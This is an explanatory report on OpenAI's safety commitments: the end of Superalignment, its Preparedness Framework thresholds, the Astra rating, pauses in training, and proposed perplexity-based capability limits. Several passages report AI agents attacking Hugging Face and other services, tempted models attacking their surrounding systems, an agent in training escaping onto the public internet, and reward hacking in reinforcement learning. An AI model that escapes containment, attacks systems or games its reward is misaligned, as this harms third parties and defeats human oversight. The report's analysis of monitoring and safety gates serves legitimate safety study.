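Reasoning models are a less clear reason for OpenAI to abandon a deadline. Their early results convinced Pachocki that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive within his lifetime, which made aligning superintelligence more urgent. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, four months after it broke up the team, so lessons from public use of these models came too late to explain the team's end. Internal results could still have influenced it.

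Steady progress from scaling has a similar weakness as an explanation. It supports the view that AI advances continuously, but OpenAI already held that view when it set the four-year goal. Leike's plan assumed a series of gradually more capable systems.

### The loss of Sutskever and Leike

If the goal depended on its two leaders, one would expect the team to have had more trouble getting resources once Sutskever lost influence, and nobody to have taken up the deadline after both left. Much of the record fits this explanation. Five of Kahn's sources said the computing shortage worsened after the board crisis, and that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's share. OpenAI disbanded the team soon after Leike left.

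Another source told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the company had underfunded the team even while Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, was leading it, and his absence made the shortage worse.

Leike's departure was also partly a result of the goal's decline, since he left over OpenAI's priorities after months of struggling for computing power. Without him and Sutskever, the goal had no strong defender inside the company. OpenAI could still have kept the deadline under a new leader, but its remaining leaders chose not to.

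### Commercial and competitive pressure

Commercial pressure would lead OpenAI to favour work that improved its products or kept it ahead of rivals. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" and the refused requests for processors both fit this explanation. Campbell testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she worked there. Warren and Trahan wrote in 2024 that OpenAI appeared to be putting commercial success ahead of safety.

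OpenAI's leaders have described financial and competitive pressure on the company. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money the company needed. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Neither said that money or competition had taken resources from the Superalignment team.

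Altman, Campbell and McCauley gave this testimony in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. The jury's advisory verdict favored OpenAI, and the judge accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict did not resolve why one research team had been short of processors.

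No public evidence shows where those processors went. OpenAI may have used them to run ChatGPT, to train reasoning models or for other research. Processors were scarce, so OpenAI may also have refused requests from every team. Competing demand for processors can explain why OpenAI gave the team too few, but it explains less well why the company stopped mentioning the date, since it could have kept repeating the date until 2027 without using any processors.

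### The parts of the 2023 plan that survived

OpenAI's approach may have changed less than it seems. Its 2023 plan was already iterative, and OpenAI expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". If OpenAI dropped only the label, it should still be using the plan's main methods.

OpenAI was still working on scalable oversight in 2025. In September 2026, Pachocki said the first of OpenAI's three priorities included building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". This approach closely resembles the 2023 plan, although the new researcher would also work on making AI more capable.

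But if this explanation were right, we would expect the commitments to survive under another name, and they did not. OpenAI no longer gave a date or promised to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had solved the problem. Altman described the computing pledge as support for safety research in general. OpenAI therefore kept much of its method but dropped the conditions outsiders could have used to judge the result.

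### The supported causes and the missing documents

The best-supported explanation is that the team lacked computing power, lost Sutskever's influence and then lost Leike, after which nobody with enough authority defended the deadline. Commercial and competitive pressure probably contributed to the computing shortage, though the evidence for this comes mainly from former employees and anonymous sources. OpenAI's leaders may also have stopped planning towards an end state because of ChatGPT or reasoning models, but no published evidence shows this.

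The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's computing budgets from July 2023 to May 2024 and a record of the requests it refused. If OpenAI refused 80% of the Superalignment team's requests and the same share of everyone else's, a shortage of computing power would be enough to explain why the team was turned down. Leike's complaint would be much stronger if OpenAI refused 80% of the team's requests but only 20% of those from product teams.

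The plans for absorbing the team would show whether OpenAI decided to absorb it before Leike resigned, and why. Drafts of the 2025 statement might show whether anyone wanted to mention the four-year goal.

An internal review of the team's progress might show that OpenAI's leaders privately concluded the goal was out of reach, a cause that neither the company nor its critics have emphasised. The December 2023 experiments gave their weakest results on the task closest to alignment, and Leike's timetable left only until mid-2025 to find techniques for aligning the automated researcher. If the leaders did reach this conclusion, they would have had good reason to tell the public, because OpenAI had hoped in 2023 that even a failure would help others to "plan appropriately".

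## Conditions for releasing and training stronger models

OpenAI stopped mentioning its four-year goal, but it kept conditions for releasing models. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, while the Superalignment team was still at work. The second version followed in April 2025, a month after OpenAI set out its continuous view of safety. Both versions also limited further training of the most dangerous models. No model reached that limit until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was already dealing with its agents' attack on Hugging Face. From then on, the company held back training as well as releases.

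### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as new if nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021. The 2025 version has three tracked categories, each with two levels.

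| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
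| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model rated High makes existing dangers significantly worse, and one rated Critical creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and must protect the model from theft while developing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

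By 2026 OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, which in its full form is the third Critical level in the table. If the research succeeds, this commitment will require OpenAI to stop developing the model unless it has already written a standard for keeping it safe.

For a release, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests and collect the results in a Capabilities Report.
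2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the model has reached High or Critical. It can first ask for a closer study, such as laboratory trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. They consider malicious users and misaligned models separately.
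4. The group recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker would try to get past refusals. OpenAI still treats their result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release. Mowshowitz had made the same point about the framework's 2023 version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, and concluded that OpenAI should set its thresholds low enough to allow for these later improvements.

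### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High and Critical | High and Critical |
| Tracked subjects | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| When to test | At least every time effective training compute doubled | Before each release the framework covers, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
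| How to judge safeguards | Repeat the capability tests with the safeguards switched on | Assess each safeguard separately |
| Emergency drills | Included | Lower priority |

Effective training compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. The forum post *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised the frequent testing in the framework's first version. It cited research in which an important ability of language models fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A developer who tests at every doubling would test at least twice during that increase.

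*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), however, explained that OpenAI could now sometimes improve a model without a major new training run. A schedule tied to training compute would miss those improvements. OpenAI also called the old way of judging safeguards flawed. A model that refuses to answer the test questions gets a low score, but anyone who gets around the refusals has its full abilities.

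OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It also split up model autonomy, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and moving the ability to carry out long attacks without direction to a list of research subjects. That ability has no threshold of its own, but OpenAI must report on misalignment risk for any model rated High or Critical in a tracked category.

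Critics of the second version thought it covered too little. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it applied only to dangers that OpenAI could name and measure. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had still not specified its response to a Critical model.

OpenAI is not known to have published a third version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. In August and September 2026 OpenAI was still using the April 2025 cybersecurity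 thresholds, almost word for word.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

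OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The model might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

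In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model. It gave two main comparisons with Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra also had other safeguards for requests it didn't refuse. The second comparison used a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which models were tempted to attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

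These are large improvements, but the framework does not define "sufficiently" with a number. OpenAI did not say in the post what refusal rate it had required, so a reader cannot tell whether 91.5% was well above that rate or whether 85% would also have passed. A perfect record in the second test also does not show that Astra never fails. If the test had consisted of 300 runs, for instance, Astra's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

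OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI accepted that this would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

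| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some training |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
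| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | An agent in a training run reaches the public internet |
| About September 25 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models again |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes guidelines on safety documentation for training |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |

### The first pause in training

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

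OpenAI began this pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). No threshold in the Preparedness Framework triggered it. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above High. The framework set a condition on further training only for Critical models, so its rules allowed training to continue at a level where agents had already done serious damage.

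OpenAI responded by extending its requirements to less capable models. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tool use for any model at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated High. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework.

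The company estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it, although the amount varies a lot between tasks. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore get about 17% less work out of its models. This 20% is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI pledged in 2023.

It is unclear whether OpenAI met the exact terms of its 2025 commitment on Critical models. It let training of Astra continue wherever the new security requirements were met, rather than halting all development. If those requirements count as the missing Critical standard, OpenAI complied. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and in August 2026 it was still planning that update, when Astra was already suspected of reaching that level.

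### The second pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run found a way onto the public internet. OpenAI had meant it to search only a stored copy of the web. The company stopped that run and, about five days later, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI would resume this work after confirming that the agent's route to the internet was closed and having its testers attack the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

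OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one incident, Condon reported, agents found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. These incidents seem to have caused little direct harm.

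OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the agent's escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause had therefore lasted about six days. OpenAI had set the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. The public learned of the restart on October 23, when OpenAI announced that it had tightened security and barred internet access during the training of its frontier models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

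### Safety documentation before training

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

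A week earlier, OpenAI had explained what such an argument should contain, in a document that Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The argument should consist of specific claims that evidence can test, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training". The developer must also state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk.

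OpenAI already had a safety case of some kind for the run that went wrong on September 20. According to its incident report, the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Writing it down did not prevent the escape, but it made clear which part of the argument had failed. A written assumption should also help a company find every other run that relies on it.

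OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about once in a billion flying hours. Proving this through test flights would take around three billion hours without a failure, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they understand. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can't make this calculation for a neural network because it has no parts with known failure rates, and OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations.

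A safety case for a training run has the added difficulty of covering abilities the model does not yet have. An aircraft's safety case describes a finished design, but a model changes throughout training and is expected to be more capable at the end than it was when its developer approved the run.

Under the guidelines, a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Bu Shuqing reported these details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training), and added that OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines. The veto gives safety staff more power than they have under the Preparedness Framework, where the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations and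 OpenAI's leaders can decide without it.

| Part of the criterion | Releasing a Critical model | Continuing a frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The run is acceptably safe, with no stated threshold |
| Of which system | That model | The model in that run |
| By when | Before release, with safeguards during development too | Before the run starts or continues |
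| On what evidence | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Structured documentation, ideally a safety case, and a dissenting report |
| Who judges | The chief executive or a delegate, subject to the board | Senior leaders, each with a veto |

### Iterative deployment at work, or a return to thresholds

In March 2025 OpenAI was already testing models throughout training, and it wanted to reduce risks even when they were "far from deployment". But it used the results to "inform" its plans, and training continued by default. Under the September 2026 guidelines, a frontier run stops unless someone can show why it should continue.

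This change can be read as iterative deployment working as designed. OpenAI used its systems, saw them fail and strengthened its safeguards before continuing. It had done the same in July after its employees' trial of the long-running model. The pauses were short, and the company had defined the Critical threshold years before needing it. On this view, gates are part of the method, and OpenAI moved them because it had learned that training could be dangerous.

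The change can also look like a partial return to the caution that OpenAI had played down in 2025. Iterative deployment was supposed to produce evidence through use, but a condition on training must be met before anyone can use the finished model. OpenAI also restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger. This is nearly the opposite of the standard Miles Brundage had feared, under which a company acts only when it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Pachocki also thought that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

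The first reading explains well how OpenAI arrived at its new rules, since each followed an incident or a test result. The second describes the rules themselves better, because a company that requires a safety argument before it trains a model is no longer relying on deployment to reveal the problems. Still, OpenAI did not return to its 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment. Each requirement applies to one model or one training run, and OpenAI does not have to convince anyone outside the company before taking the next step.

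### Who controls the conditions

Critics can object that OpenAI writes these conditions, judges whether it has met them, and can change them. Its leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

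OpenAI defends changing the framework by calling it a "living document" that it must update as it learns, to keep the rules from becoming obsolete. The 2025 revision supports this, because it replaced a misleading way of judging safeguards. A rule left unchanged since December 2023 would also not have restricted most training of High models in August 2026. But OpenAI can also use revisions to drop inconvenient rules, and outsiders may find it hard to tell these changes from corrections.

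Astra is the best test so far of whether OpenAI keeps to its thresholds. OpenAI left its definition of Critical unchanged for more than a year and then applied it to Astra, even though this meant delays and a restricted release. If OpenAI moved its thresholds whenever they became inconvenient, it would have raised this one. But it had defined only the level of danger in advance. It decided which safeguards would be enough in the weeks after August 7, when it already had a model waiting for release, and then judged that Astra had them.

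Outside assessors could make this easier to check. In September OpenAI proposed that they examine safety cases for both training and release, and check whether staff had followed the conditions. They would not be able to veto a training run. OpenAI also wanted developers to have time to fix problems before the assessors published their findings, and to be able to request redactions. Those terms are reasonable for security flaws, which attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a company had ignored its own rules.

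A company's conditions for releasing or training stronger models bind only that company, even if they are well audited. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards when a rival does so, which reflects this weakness. Limits shared between companies would make that exception less necessary.

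## Proposed limits on how capable models may become

OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's essay *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In it, they proposed limits that all the leading AI companies would share. Their first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold.

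Under the second principle, the whole industry would use the kind of gate that OpenAI already used for its own releases and training runs. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

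The first principle is the larger change because it ties the permitted level of AI to what people can do. Altman said on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). For example, better tools for inspecting a model might justify a higher limit.

### Why alignment would no longer be enough

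In a 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman warned that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In 2023, OpenAI's goal was to get systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. By the essay's reasoning, OpenAI could achieve that and people might still lose control of a system that was trying to do exactly what they wanted.

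Suppose a government asks an aligned superintelligence to redesign the national power grid. The AI produces an honest plan, but the engineers who review it can understand only a small part of it. They can approve or reject it, but they can't tell whether it contains a choice they would object to. If the last ten plans worked, they will probably approve this one too. The engineers are then no longer making the decisions, even though the AI has obeyed every instruction.

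Whether this counts as a failure of alignment depends on the definition. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had required systems to stay responsive to human oversight. A system perfectly aligned in that sense would stop when told to, but people would still have to know when to tell it, which becomes harder the further the system exceeds their understanding.

A defender of the 2023 goal could answer that a perfectly aligned AI would explain itself and slow down whenever people couldn't keep up. This is a good answer if people can be sure the AI is perfectly aligned, but a misaligned AI might give equally convincing explanations. So a limit on capability also guards against the failure Mowshowitz feared most in 2023, in which nearly everyone wrongly believes that alignment has been solved.

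If alignment has succeeded, the limit would delay whatever good the stronger system could do. Altman and Brockman still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

### The limit OpenAI's leaders raised in 2023

Altman and Brockman had discussed limits before, in *Governance of superintelligence*, which they published with Sutskever in May 2023, six weeks before OpenAI announced Superalignment. They suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced AI grows each year. They also suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems and require audits. They did not want similar standards for technology far below that level, and they wanted the public to set the bounds for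 powerful systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

Suppose capability stands at 100 on some index. Under a yearly limit of 10 points, a developer could reach 150 in five years even if nobody had become any better at monitoring its models. A threshold at 110 would hold the developer there until it showed that its safeguards were good enough, which might take a month or ten years. The 2026 proposal, which uses a threshold, therefore links capability to safety more tightly than the yearly limit did, but it does not include the earlier proposal's inspectors.

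### Pretraining loss and perplexity

To enforce any such limit, developers need a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki (2026) had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Pachocki described this as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. He believed most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

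Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = exp(loss)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average is the loss, about 1.07, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.9. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, which lowers both the loss and the perplexity.

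OpenAI published the loss as "log-perplexity". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated with the natural logarithm, so the unit is nats per token. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The last two columns below convert OpenAI's values on that basis.

| Model or range | Loss, in nats per token | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
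| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| The next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Models began producing major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki's next window is from 0.70 down to 0.68. Altman and Brockman did not adopt that window as a limit.

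The differences look small because they are per-token averages. A gap of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 20-token line of code, so GPT-6.2 Astra would typically give the correct line about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 does.

The measurements cover 13 models, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the older rate, OpenAI would take about a year and a half to get from its November model to the top of the next window and more than two years to reach the bottom. At the newer rate, it would take two and a half to four months, so any agreement on a first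 limit in that range would have to come quickly.

However, the recent rate is based on less than a year of data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted its test set was small.

Pachocki chose perplexity for several reasons, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The measure sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and models do not max it out as they do ordinary benchmarks. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which OpenAI's agents had caused trouble during 2026.

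A limit on loss would also account for improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Legislators in California and New York have used computing power to decide which models count as frontier models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, because Anthropic's training methods had improved so much.

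Altman and Brockman's first principle, however, requires comparing AI with people, which perplexity does not do. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code would not change as human abilities grew. Someone would have to decide what loss corresponds to a system that people can still control, and revise that judgement as people became more capable.

### The missing number, verifier and penalty

Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Faisal added that they proposed no timetable and no role for governments. Two months earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

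They said the first test should concern monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably keep track of what a model is doing as it becomes more capable. Pachocki had likewise proposed that developers keep to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone". Neither he nor Altman and Brockman set such a milestone, which might, for example, require monitors to catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts.

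Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That was accurate the day the proposal appeared, because it set no number for a training run to exceed, but it is too harsh a judgment of the idea. A threshold could hold a company back for years if an outsider decided when the company's safeguards were sufficient. If each company decides for itself, competition will push it towards concluding that its safeguards are sufficient, which was the problem that shared rules were supposed to solve.

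Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarised four difficulties that Pachocki himself had named:

- Scores from different developers are hard to compare.
- A score does not correspond to any particular ability that a developer could test and act on.
- The measure misses progress made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some text, such as a programmer's choice of a variable name, is partly unpredictable for any model.

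The second difficulty matters most for choosing a threshold. Researchers could match 0.76 to the mathematical results only after seeing those results. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. If the next window brings a new ability to evade monitoring, developers might learn exactly where it begins only by passing that point.

### Anthropic's reply

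Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the companies' published loss curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. So the loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra does not mean that Claude is three times better at prediction.

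Even a shared test set would not be enough if the companies divided text differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, for a total loss of 200 nats. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token will be 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters would remove the difference. The problem may affect OpenAI's own curve, since GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz was concerned that the company might not have corrected for the change. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily create a shared data set. That would also make scores easier for outsiders to check, since they can't check those based on OpenAI's private code.

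Kaplan's stronger objection concerns gains after pretraining. He compared the published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
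| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but no maximum. A limit on capability has to restrict the maximum, which a limit on loss does not reliably do.

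This is a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses such gains, and had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He and Kaplan disagreed about how heavily limits should rely on loss, and about what developers would do if limits relied on it heavily.

### How developers might respond to a loss limit

Companies usually want their models to look better on a test, but under this limit a company would want its model to look worse. Kaplan argued that the company would lose almost nothing by making it look worse. It could change how it finishes pretraining, or train towards a slightly different objective, and then recover the model's abilities with reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, but they do pay for capability, so a company that held down its score on a capability index would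 have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Larsen and colleagues gave the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be very capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. In some cases it could be unclear whether a company was cheating or had found a new way to train.

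A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, which Kaplan thought could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments. A badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to pursue its score at the expense of what its developers intended, and heavier training makes this problem worse.

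As evidence, he cited four models that went through later training at the same time. In Anthropic's automated audits, their scores for misaligned behaviour were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower scores are better, so behaviour improved as the pretrained model became stronger.

Four models from one company are limited evidence, and Kaplan called it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour. OpenAI's main worry, that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, also counts against his argument. Kaplan accepted that this was happening but expected monitoring models to improve too. On balance, he thought it riskier to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

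Larsen and colleagues worried more about unused progress. If companies stop training models with lower loss but keep improving their methods, the improvements accumulate. Six months of research at the 2026 rate would lower loss by about 0.08 nats, around half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could make that improvement all at once. They also thought that later training alone might be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the limit.

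They supported the proposal anyway, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. A delay gives people more time to work on safety, and companies could lift a limit gradually to avoid a sudden jump. They would have liked the proposal much more if it had also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

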